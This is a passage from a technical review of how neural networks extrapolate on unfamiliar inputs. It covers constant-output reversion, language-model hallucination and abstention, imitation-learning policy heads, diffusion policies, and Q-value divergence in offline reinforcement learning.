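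They then add a single bias at the output and prove that it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin. The bias therefore reflects the label frequencies in the whole training set only if these borderline examples have a similar mix of labels.

Research on neural collapse gives a related account. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class gather around that class's mean, and the means spread out symmetrically. *NECO* (2023) reports that the average feature vector of unfamiliar data also becomes more nearly perpendicular to the class means as training continues, and bases a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs on this observation.

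Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, build on this for networks that learn tasks one after another. They found that soon after a network stops training on a class, the class's average features have almost no component in the directions of the current class means, like those of a class the network has never seen. They prove that weight decay then multiplies what is left of the average by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the average takes about 69,000 steps to halve. The features of individual images can still scatter widely around the average, so a network can be confident about particular strange images even when their average features are close to zero.

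### Where the pattern fails

Evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar images produce smaller features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that when a CIFAR-10 network receives images of house numbers, their features lie closer to zero than those of familiar images. *AdaSCALE* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that unfamiliar images often cause abnormally high activations. Both can be true of the same image, since the features (5, 0, 0, 0) have a higher peak than (3, 3, 3, 3) but a smaller overall length. Even when the overall length is small, a few very strong activations may be enough to produce a confident answer.

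Kang and colleagues describe two cases where their hypothesis failed. In the first, they made small pixel changes to digits, chosen to raise the network's loss. The outputs moved further from the OCS than on ordinary digits, and the features were larger at every layer they measured. The second case involved a network that estimates ages from faces. Blur moved its outputs towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, enlarged the features and raised the predicted ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They included a qualification in the title of an earlier workshop version of the paper, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*.

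Ordinary objects can have the same effect as adversarial changes. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that foreign artefacts in medical images can produce predictions as confident as those on normal images, and suggests that this happens when an artefact resembles a pattern the network uses for diagnosis. All these exceptions fit the proposed mechanism, because the unusual part of the input aligns with the network's weights. They also show that how unusual an input is isn't enough to predict whether the output will revert to the constant.

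### How this fits with unlimited growth

Scaling up an input increases its influence relative to the biases, while unfamiliar content reduces it. In the scan example, the unfamiliar image added only 0.06 to a bias of −1.39. If every pixel value were 100 times as large, the image would add 6.25 in a ReLU network with no other biases, and the probability of "ill" would rise from 21% to 99%. The same network can therefore predict roughly the training label frequencies for an unfamiliar scan of normal brightness, yet become nearly certain if that scan's pixel values are much larger.

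Softmax and normalisation limit what some networks can output. Rocha and colleagues add that outputs can also settle when inputs are very unfamiliar and have many dimensions, because the outputs then depend on little more than the network's biases. They therefore restrict their claim about divergence to unnormalised networks whose outputs can take any value.

Networks can revert without normalisation. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no normalisation, batch normalisation or layer normalisation, and the features shrank similarly in all three. Normalisation isn't sufficient for reversion either, because the plateaus in the theory of Ziomek and colleagues can differ between directions and need not equal the OCS. Layer normalisation can also undo the shrinkage, because it rescales small features to normal size. The output still becomes constant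 if biases are added before the rescaling and are much larger than what remains of the input.

Having many input dimensions doesn't stop outputs from growing either, since Hein and colleagues' networks became near-certain on images of scaled-up noise. The number of dimensions probably still matters, because more dimensions let features vary in more directions that the weights barely respond to. A network with one input has only two directions to learn, whereas a 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, and training may leave the weights insensitive to most combinations of them.

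Transformers that learn from examples supplied with the query can also settle at constants. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested one on regression with ten inputs and reports that its predictions levelled off at finite values as the query moved outside the range of the examples. The normalised error rose from 0.229 to 0.768 when the inputs were spread three times as widely as in training, and with wider spreads it stayed near the error of always answering zero. A model that reverted to the average target would show this pattern if the targets average zero, but one that levelled off at the wrong value could produce a similar error.

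Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an idealised proof for TabPFN and TabICL, transformers that receive a labelled table and predict the label of a new row. Attention weights the rows of the table by their similarity to the new one. If the new row is equally similar to all of them, the weights even out, and every such new row gets the same prediction. Accuracy is then the share of these new rows that have the predicted label. The researchers describe this result as the limit of a trend and defend the assumption of equal similarity only for a single attention layer, whereas both models have several. However, in a plain attention layer, scaling up the query (the vector computed from the new row) increases the differences between similarity scores, so the weight concentrates on one row instead of evening out.

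Four measurements can show which kind of behaviour to expect from a particular network:

1. Calculate the OCS from the training targets, and measure how far each output on strange inputs is from it. Averaging the outputs first can mislead, because confident predictions of ten different classes can average to something close to 10% each.
2. At each layer, divide the average length of Wφ(x) on strange inputs by its average length on ordinary held-out inputs. A ratio that falls well below 1 in the later layers means that the input's effect is fading.
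3. Set Wφ(x) to zero at a late layer, keep the biases and read the output. This is the constant that complete fading would lead to, and it may differ from the OCS.
4. If real inputs could grow, multiply some strange ones by 2, 10 and 100. An output that has settled may start to move again.

### When the constant means "abstain"

The OCS depends on the loss and the targets, so a designer can choose them to make the fallback a cautious one. Kang and colleagues tested this on selective classification, in which a program may decline to answer. It receives +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally likely classes, a blind guess is worth

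0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

A network can learn to predict the reward for each option, either choosing a class or abstaining, by minimizing squared error. The program then picks the option with the highest predicted reward. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the program abstains when the network's outputs revert to the OCS.

Partial reversion is enough for this to work. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 1 for choosing the right class on a familiar image. If its output moves a fraction s of the way to the OCS, that prediction becomes 1 − 4.5s, which falls below 0 once s exceeds about 22%. The penalty for a wrong answer also has to be large enough. If it were only 0.1, a blind guess would earn 0.01 on average, so the network would fall back to guessing.

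The researchers compared this approach with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, furniture images and two sets of photographs with unfamiliar subclasses. Both earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the data became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and outperformed the classifier by a growing margin. It also came fairly close to an "oracle" classifier, whose confidence threshold was optimized on the unfamiliar test data.

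The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it couldn't abstain. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 80%, so a classifier that abstained below 80% confidence would have been a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that better methods probably exist and present the experiment as evidence that the choice of loss matters. The method also relies on reversion, so it can fail whenever outputs don't fall back to the constant. For example, a predicted reward can take any value, so an image whose pixel values keep growing could push the prediction for some class back above 0.

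### What language models say when they do not know

A language model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning). In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the model's fallback depends mainly on the fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The model cannot work out the answers to these unfamiliar examples, but it can lower its loss by learning which kind of response usually goes with them. The best such response is a "blind guess", defined like the OCS but over the unfamiliar examples only.

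In one test of this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. When those answers were half B and half C, the predictions approached 50% for each of these two letters, even though the answers to the familiar training questions were still evenly spread over all four.

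A second experiment used trivia questions. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another was trained to give that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar, while the second gave it about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The increase therefore depended on which training questions had that answer, not just on how many did.

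The same holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of target answers. With a reward of +2 for a correct letter and −3 for a wrong one, a blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

For longer texts, such as biographies, a separate reward model usually supplies the rewards, and it too can fall back to a constant on unfamiliar inputs. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it will overrate unfamiliar claims and so encourage fabrication. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on texts written by the same pretrained model. That model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar topics, so the unfamiliar examples mostly receive low scores. The table gives the average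 share of claims that were true in the finished models' texts.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on target texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model produced far fewer false facts than the one fine-tuned on target texts and at least as many true ones, so the gain didn't come only from writing less. The same automatic fact-checker labelled the training texts and scored the results, which may have inflated the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, but both reward models had this advantage. The experiments also covered models fine-tuned for a single task, and the researchers say their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

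Chat models appear to decline to answer because of an active internal signal, not just because the input's effect fades. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in a model's activations that mark a person or thing as known or unknown. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" direction led a model to invent an answer.

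This signal can be too weak to prevent an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the score of the top word that could begin an answer with the score of the top word that could begin an admission of ignorance. The answer word scored higher on 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% between models. Components in earlier layers pushed the models towards answering, and components in later layers pushed them towards abstaining, but often too weakly to prevent an answer. A small network that read these components' activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did.

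## What an imitation policy does in states it was never shown

An imitation policy's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a bad price estimate for one flat does not change the next flat. A steering error moves the car, so the next camera image shows the road from a position the demonstrator may never have been in. Watson and Peters's *Sample-Efficient Online Imitation Learning using Pretrained Behavioural Cloning Policies* notes that wrong actions in unseen states accumulate. If a policy makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 0.1% chance of taking the car outside the demonstrated states, the chance that this happens within a minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

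Once the car is in a state far from the training data, a policy that steers towards the lane soon returns it to familiar states, while one that steers away makes the next input even less familiar.

A modest disturbance can change the network's input by a large amount, because robot software often divides each measurement by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. If a wrist joint's angle had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, a knock that turns the joint by 0.3 radians changes the network's input by 30.

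### One straight tail behind three action heads

The action head, the last part of a policy, turns the policy's internal features into an action. The earlier steering network computed a number z from the car's offset x, and three common heads use z differently. A plain regression head sends z to the wheels as the command. A tanh head sends tanh(z), which lies between the action limits −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). A softmax head treats z as the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left".

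Now suppose the demonstrator eases off near the edge of the recorded range, perhaps because the road is rough there, and training adds the unit 2·ReLU(x − 0.8) to fit this. Below 0.8 metres, z stays the same. Above 0.8 metres, it becomes 0.5x − 1.35 instead of −1.5x + 0.25.

| Head | Original, x = 1 | Original, x = 10 | Eased off, x = 1 | Eased off, x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | −1.25 | −14.75 | −0.85 | 3.65 |
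| Tanh | −0.85 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.999 |
| Softmax, probability of "right" | 22% | 0.00004% | 30% | 97% |

At 1 metre, both versions of the tanh policy steer left, with commands that differ by 0.16. At 10 metres, they steer at full lock in opposite directions. This difference at 10 metres comes from the last 20 centimetres of data, a tenth of the recorded range.

The policy with the extra unit stops correcting at 2.7 metres, where z crosses zero. If the command sets how fast the car moves sideways, a car that starts closer than that returns to the lane, and one that starts farther out drives away from it. Someone who tested the policy at 2 metres would see a gentle left command of −0.34 and might conclude that it recovers well. The network fits the demonstrations correctly, so a lower training loss wouldn't have helped.

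The tanh and softmax heads behave alike because they use the same curve, with tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1, so a tanh output near an action limit corresponds to a softmax probability near 0 or 1. Plain regression usually ends up at a limit too, because a steering wheel turns only so far and the software clips larger commands. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, a softmax over many steering angles puts nearly all its probability on one angle, but that angle need not be at either end of the range.

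Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) plot this collapse for a policy with a single state variable in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. They call the behaviour of standard policies outside the data undefined, and report that the actions typically go to their limits because the network extrapolates and tanh then squashes the result. Watson and Peters repeated the plot with two more flexible kinds of policy, normalising flows and diffusion models, and found similarly undefined behaviour. The plots are illustrations, and neither paper counts how often the collapse occurs. Still, the calculation above gives good reason to expect it whenever z has a tail that isn't flat.

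### A spread that shrinks or goes to extremes

Many policies output a distribution over actions, and its spread could in principle serve as a warning that a state is unfamiliar. In the usual design, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the program samples u from the Gaussian they define, and the action is tanh(u).

Many networks compute the logarithm of σ, and this logarithm may also have a straight tail. If the tail slopes down, σ shrinks exponentially, and the policy takes almost the same action every time. If it slopes up, σ eventually outgrows μ, and the policy chooses at random between hard left and hard right rather than steering cautiously. With μ = −14.75 and σ = 100, for example, about 55% of draws give a command below −0.9, 44% give one above 0.9, and only 1% fall in between. Spreading the actions roughly evenly over the whole range would take a μ near 0 and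 a σ near 0.9, and nothing about two straight tails makes those values likely.

In practice, the spread of a policy's actions often shrinks away from the demonstrated states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained a Gaussian policy on 25 demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. Its variance was small near the demonstrated states and close to zero elsewhere. In five training runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as training continued.

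They attribute the collapse to limited capacity, which the network uses to fit the demonstrations. That could explain why the variance is uninformative elsewhere, but not why it falls. A likelier reason is that as the mean becomes more accurate at the demonstrated states, training lowers log σ there, and in an unnormalised ReLU network each such step tends to change the output even more at distant states.

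A small σ can cause trouble even if nobody runs the cloned policy directly. Some reinforcement learning methods use it as a reference and penalise a new policy for departing from it. For Gaussian policies, the penalty includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²

where μ₀ and σ₀ belong to the cloned policy. If the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 1,250 when σ₀ is 0.01. The new policy therefore has to copy the cloned one most closely in exactly those states where no demonstrator showed what to do.

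To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same mean, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. New policies trained with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. Those trained with the variance of a Gaussian process, which grows away from the data, succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The networks' variances already had a floor of about 0.01, so keeping them above zero was not enough. Penalizing small variances during training did not prevent the collapse either.

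### Diffusion and flow policies

A diffusion or flow policy turns random noise into an action over several steps, taking the state into account at each one, as *VINE* (2026) describes. In a flow policy with K steps, the update is

a_(k+1) = a_k + b(a_k, o, t_k)/K

where o is the observation, t_k runs from 0 towards 1, and b is a network that returns a direction. Training mixes a recorded action a with noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, and teaches the network to return a − z.

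If b is a ReLU network without normalisation, every step is piecewise affine. Composing piecewise-affine functions gives another one, so for any fixed noise the finished action is also piecewise affine in the observation. By the lemma about rays, the action is eventually affine along any ray of observations. This fits the plots by Watson and Peters, where the state is a single number that grows. Diffusion policies used in practice often contain normalisation and other layers that this argument doesn't cover.

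With a strange photograph, only the observation is unfamiliar. The action side of the input still starts as the same kind of noise the network saw in training. Suppose the demonstrations contain only the commands −0.6 and 0.6, equally often, and the observation has no effect. At t = 0.9, a nearly finished command of 0.2 could be a noisy version of either, but 0.6 is about two billion times as likely to have produced it. The remaining steps therefore lead to 0.6, a command from the demonstrations, rather than to 0, the average of all the commands.

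He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found something similar on a real robot arm. They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each cup position. They then compared its action sequences with the recorded ones, using a similarity score that is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a sequence halfway between the two nearest demonstrations. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely copied one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. It also replayed recorded sequences, with scores near 1, when the researchers added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting or replaced a camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

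He and colleagues conclude that the policy works like a lookup table and falls back to one or two sequences when it is shown strange images. Their evidence for replay is strong, but their evidence for a fixed fallback is weaker. They replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera could still have supplied useful information. The cup also stayed at a training position, and the policy replayed the right sequence for that position in five of the seven distractor scenes. It may therefore have kept choosing one sequence partly because it correctly recognized where the cup was. In the other two scenes, the arm replayed the wrong demonstration, which could look competent to someone watching.

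The size of the dataset probably matters too. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a large diffusion network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced those points, but with 100,000 points it filled in the outline. A policy trained on far more than 30 demonstrations may therefore replay them less exactly.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) disputes the lookup-table account for tasks that need precision. On the simulated Tool-Hang task, a policy that combined the actions from the five most similar recorded states succeeded at most 12% of the time, far less often than flow or regression policies. This rules out lookup by raw state as an explanation of the flow and regression policies' success, but not lookup by a network's learned features, which He and colleagues propose. Success rates also don't show what a policy does when given a picture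 of a cat.

Pan and colleagues trained regression and flow policies with the same networks and compared them in states just off the demonstrated path. The two had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues then moved the robot off the path by adding noise to recorded actions in the simulator, and measured how far each policy's next action was from the closest weighted combination of the demonstrator's actions in similar states. The flow policies stayed closer, and they also completed Tool-Hang 78% of the time, against 58% for regression.

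This distance can't detect every kind of bad action. Because the weights can take any value, the distance is zero both for an action a hundred times as large as the demonstrator's and for no action at all. A low distance near the data therefore doesn't rule out runaway outputs further away.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from modelling a distribution of actions. Pan and colleagues built a policy that generates each action in only two steps, with noise in training but none when it acts. It succeeded on Tool-Hang 80% of the time, and removing either the second step or the training noise lowered this to 54%. They suggest that generating an action in steps is a small imitation problem, because an imperfect first step gives the second an unfamiliar input, and that training noise prepares the network for such inputs. They have no explanation for why the policy stays closer to the demonstrator's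 actions than regression does.

There is less evidence about large robot policies. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of π0, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, with a flow head and with a regression head. On long simulated tasks, the flow version succeeded 81.6% of the time and the regression version 78.0%. Both versions had trained on tasks of this kind, so the small gap doesn't show that they act similarly far from their training data.

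### A head that searches for the action

An implicit policy takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a single number, called the energy. *Decisiveness in Imitation Learning for Robots* (Florence and Lynch, 2021) explains that training makes this number low for the demonstrator's actions and high for others. To act, the program searches the permitted actions for the one with the lowest energy.

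In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues compared implicit models with ordinary regression, using almost identical ReLU networks and the same data. When the input was a single number, the implicit models often extended the straight piece nearest the edge of the data, much as regression does.

This line stops at the limits of the search range. Suppose the driver always steers −x, the permitted commands run from −1 to 1, and the learned energy is |a + x|. At x = 0.5, the energy is lowest at a = −0.5, which matches the driver's command. At x = 10, the energy is a + 10 over the whole range, so it is lowest at the limit, −1. Other fully connected ReLU energy networks should usually behave the same way. When x is very large, it determines which units are on, because a can vary only between −1 and 1. The energy is then a straight line in a, which is lowest at one end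 of the range unless it is flat.

The two kinds of model differed sharply on images. Florence and colleagues trained networks to report the position of a small green dot in a picture. With 10 training pictures, the regression model did badly everywhere, and with 30 it could locate dots between the training positions but was still inaccurate outside the region they covered. The implicit model did well in both places, and with little data its test error was 10 to 100 times smaller than the regression model's. This is good evidence that the choice of head affects outputs on unfamiliar images, but the implicit network also combined its inputs differently, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the head's effect.

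Florence and Lynch also report that their robot kept working when people interfered with it, although its training data contained no hands. They don't show a regression policy under the same interference, so it is hard to know how much of this robustness comes from the head.

### What sets a policy's default

One view is that a policy's default far from its training data depends on the architecture and other inductive biases, and very little on the demonstrations. The best argument for this is that policies trained on the same demonstrations can act differently far from them if they have different output heads. In the green-dot experiment, the two models had different heads but were trained on the same pictures and positions. Watson and colleagues changed the last layer's features so that the policy's distribution returns to a chosen prior, and the actions no longer collapsed to the limits.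 If the demonstrations determined what a policy does far from them, changing the head or the features should have made little difference.

The modified steering network is a counterexample to the strong version of this view. A small change to the demonstrations reverses the action it outputs far from its training data, even though its architecture and loss stay the same.

Kang and colleagues' image models often drifted towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), the constant output that minimises the training loss. If a policy reverts to it fully, the recorded actions and the loss determine its default action, whatever the architecture. Under squared error, for example, the default is the mean recorded action, so if a driver's average throttle rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the default throttle does too.

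But the loss and data don't guarantee that a policy reverts. Kang and colleagues' Gaussian models predicted a larger variance on unfamiliar images, while Rudner and colleagues' policies predicted a smaller one in unfamiliar states. Both groups trained their models to maximise a Gaussian likelihood, so the loss can't explain the difference. The inputs probably explain it, because Rudner and colleagues' door task used only 39 measurements of the hand and door instead of images, which may leave a network far fewer directions to ignore. The architectures also differed, so settling the question would require testing both kinds of input with closely matched networks.

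Diffusion policies also fit the reply only partly. For them, the best output that ignores the observation is a random draw from all the demonstrated action sequences. The policy that He and colleagues trained did produce demonstrated sequences, as expected from the loss and data. But a policy that had fully reverted to such random draws would have drawn from all 30 sequences, and this one kept producing one or two.

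The architecture, the head and the kind of input therefore seem to determine whether a policy defaults to an action limit, a replayed demonstration or a constant. The demonstrations and the loss strongly influence which limit, demonstration or constant it is. An engineer who knew only the architecture could predict that the steering policy goes to full lock at 10 metres, but not in which direction.

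### Why the average demonstrated action can be a bad one

A default that engineers can predict may still be dangerous. Suppose a driver held the throttle at 0.5 in 90% of the recorded frames and braked at −1 in the other 10%. A policy trained with squared error that reverts to its optimal constant solution (OCS) will output the mean of these actions, 0.35, and so keep accelerating in a scene it can't interpret, such as a road covered in smoke. That mean reflects how often the driver accelerated on familiar roads, which has little to do with how a careful driver would act on an unfamiliar one.

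Other losses don't solve this. With absolute error, the constant output is the median, 0.5, so the policy accelerates harder. With a softmax over "accelerate" and "brake", the constant output is 90% "accelerate" and 10% "brake", so a program that takes the more probable action never brakes.

The average action can be bad in familiar scenes too. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive into it. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) says that cloned policies that can represent only one preferred action are likely to choose the mean when several actions are suitable.

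Pan and colleagues found that averaging actions does less harm on common robot benchmarks than many researchers had assumed. They drew 64 actions from a flow policy in each state and had the robot carry out their average. Success fell only from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, and by 2 percentage points on two other tasks. But they averaged actions for one familiar state at a time, where the policy's options turned out to be similar. The OCS averages over every state in the dataset, including those that called for opposite actions, so the benchmark result is no reason to trust the OCS.

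Averaging each part of an action separately can also combine parts that don't belong together. If left and right turns balance out in the recordings, the mean steering command is 0. With a mean throttle of 0.35, the car then accelerates straight ahead and drives off the road at a bend.

The effect of the constant output also depends on how the designers encode actions. If a robot arm's policy outputs changes in position, and the demonstrated movements roughly cancel out, their mean is close to zero and reverting to it almost stops the arm. If the policy outputs target positions, reverting to the mean moves the gripper towards the average demonstrated position, even if there are obstacles in the way.

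## What a learned value function says about untried actions

Training a policy against a critic can steer it towards unfamiliar actions, whereas an imitation policy reaches unfamiliar states by accident. A critic, or Q-function, is a value function that estimates how good each action is in each state. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates.

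Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest estimate will typically be about 2.5. The same errors in a network that predicts prices would do little harm on average, but a policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which here is the largest overestimate. Most critics also learn from targets computed partly from their own estimates, so the overestimate becomes part of the training targets.

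### How an estimate becomes a training target

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Each recording contains a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. The critic learns to match the Bellman target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in the next state, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training on such targets is called bootstrapping. The recordings contain s, a, r and s′, but they may not include π(s′) or any similar action, so the target can depend on the critic's output for an action nobody took.

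Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes "extrapolation error". They trained DDPG, a standard method with a policy network and a critic, on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot while a second learned from the same recordings without acting. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent learned only from recordings of a trained expert. It soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

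An agent that can act can correct such errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings can't test its estimates this way.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the errors add up. Let ζ_k be the critic's total error after k rounds of training, and δ_k the new error from imperfectly fitting the targets in round k. Then

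ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max E[ζ_(k−1)(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over next actions a′ and the average E is over next states. If the new error never exceeds δ, the total levels off at δ/(1 − γ) at most, which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. But training never directly reduces δ_k for untried actions, so it can keep growing. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this. When Kumar and colleagues trained a critic on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, the robot's actual returns were negative while the critic's estimates were large and positive, and increasing the number of recordings did not close the gap.

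Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in a table instead of a network, learning from the recordings gives the correct values for a slightly different problem, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 0, untried actions have a value of 0. A network's estimates for untried actions don't stay fixed, because each correction to the estimate for a recorded action also changes the estimates for other actions.

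### A loop with one state

Value estimates can grow without bound even when there is no reward. Suppose there is a single state, every action leads back to it, and every reward is 0, so the true value of every action is 0. Actions can range from −1 to 1, but the recordings contain only the action 0.6. The critic is Q(a) = w·a, with a single weight w, and the discount is 0.99.

If w starts slightly above zero, the highest estimate is at action 1, where it equals w. The target for action 0.6 is therefore 0.99w, and to match it exactly, the new weight w′ must satisfy 0.6w′ = 0.99w:

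w′ = (0.99/0.6)·w = 1.65w

Starting from w = 0.01, the estimate for action 1 is about 1.5 after 10 refits and 224 after 20. Starting from w = −0.01 gives the same numbers, because action −1 then has the highest estimate and the first refit makes the weight positive. Many programs compute targets from an older copy of the critic that they update only occasionally. That doesn't help here, because an exact refit already keeps the targets fixed until the critic has matched them.

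The estimates can shrink instead if a is replaced by a feature φ(a) that levels off, so that Q(a) = w·φ(a). If φ(1) is only 1.005 times φ(0.6), each refit multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.995, and they halve about every 137 refits. They grow if φ(1)/φ(0.6) is above 1/0.99, or about 1.01. At a ratio of 1.02, they grow about 17,000-fold in 1,000 refits. A tanh feature therefore prevents the explosion only if it has almost levelled off by action 0.6. One that levels off at 10 is still nearly straight between 0.6 and 1, so w can grow forever even though the feature is bounded.

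Adding a few recordings of action 1 doesn't stop the straight critic's estimates from growing either. If half the recordings are at 0.6 and half at 1, the best fit multiplies w by 0.99 × 1.6/1.36, or about 1.16. The estimates shrink only if at least about 96% of the recordings are at action 1. This is an extreme case of what Fujimoto and colleagues call "training mismatch", in which the recordings include the policy's actions too rarely. A critic flexible enough to fit both points separately would need far fewer recordings of action 1.

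Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove a similar result for a small ReLU critic. Their problem has four states, and only one action earns a reward. The recordings include that action, so they contain everything needed to act optimally. They also include an unrewarded step from a state with feature 1 to one with a larger feature β, but no actions taken from that second state. When β exceeds 1/γ, the critic's weight grows without limit, as in the one-state loop. The estimate for a worthless first action grows with it and eventually exceeds the estimate for the rewarded one. Gulcehre and colleagues stress that they prove only that divergence can happen, not how often it does.

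### Testing for self-excitation

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to ordinary networks using the neural tangent kernel Θ. Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x\* be the next state and the action with the highest estimate there. Raising the estimate at x by 1 raises the estimate at x\* by Θ(x\*, x)/Θ(x, x), which moves the target by γ times that amount. If the target rises by more than 1, it moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. Yue and colleagues call this "self-excitation". In the one-state loop, the target moves by 0.99 × 0.6/0.36 = 1.65, the same factor as before.

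With many recordings, let u be the list of gaps between the critic's estimates and their targets. A small training step of size η changes it to

u′ = (I + ηA)u, with A = γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X)

Here X lists the recorded inputs, X\* lists the next inputs with their highest-rated actions, and each G is the table of kernel values between two lists. The largest eigenvalue of A is the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If the SEEM is positive, at least one combination of gaps grows with every step. The one-state loop has a SEEM of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.234. With the levelled-off feature, scaled so that φ(0.6) = 1, the SEEM is about −0.005.

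Yue and colleagues tested SEEM on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. They varied the discount between runs, and the value estimates exceeded a million in exactly the runs where SEEM was positive. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply.

The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow. In a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, they should reach infinity after a finite number of steps, because the kernel grows with the weights. Using data from steps 450 to 500 of one run, the researchers predicted that this would happen at step 605, and the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers at that step. With Adam, a more common training algorithm, the estimates should grow as time raised to the power of the number of layers, and a three-layer critic's estimates did grow roughly as the cube of time.

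These predictions assume that the highest-rated actions and the direction of the kernel have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed both in their experiments but could not fully explain why. Part of the reason is that the chosen actions reached the limits of the permitted range and could go no further. The analysis also leaves out a slowly updated copy of the critic for computing targets and a constraint on the policy, both of which most practical methods include.

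### What layer normalisation fixes

Yue and colleagues found that, in a ReLU network with two inputs and no normalisation, changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Actions in the benchmarks can't go as far as 4, but the one-state loop shows that a ratio just above 1.01 can be enough to make values diverge. With layer normalisation, the output changed most at (0.1, 0.2) and less at points farther away.

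This should help because normalisation right after the first layer of a very wide network makes Θ(x, x) equal to the same constant C for every input, as the earlier theory describes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Θ(x\*, x) is then at most C, so with one recording SEEM is at most (γ − 1)C, which is negative. This guarantee doesn't hold with many recordings, because the critic can extend a difference between two nearby recordings into a steep trend.

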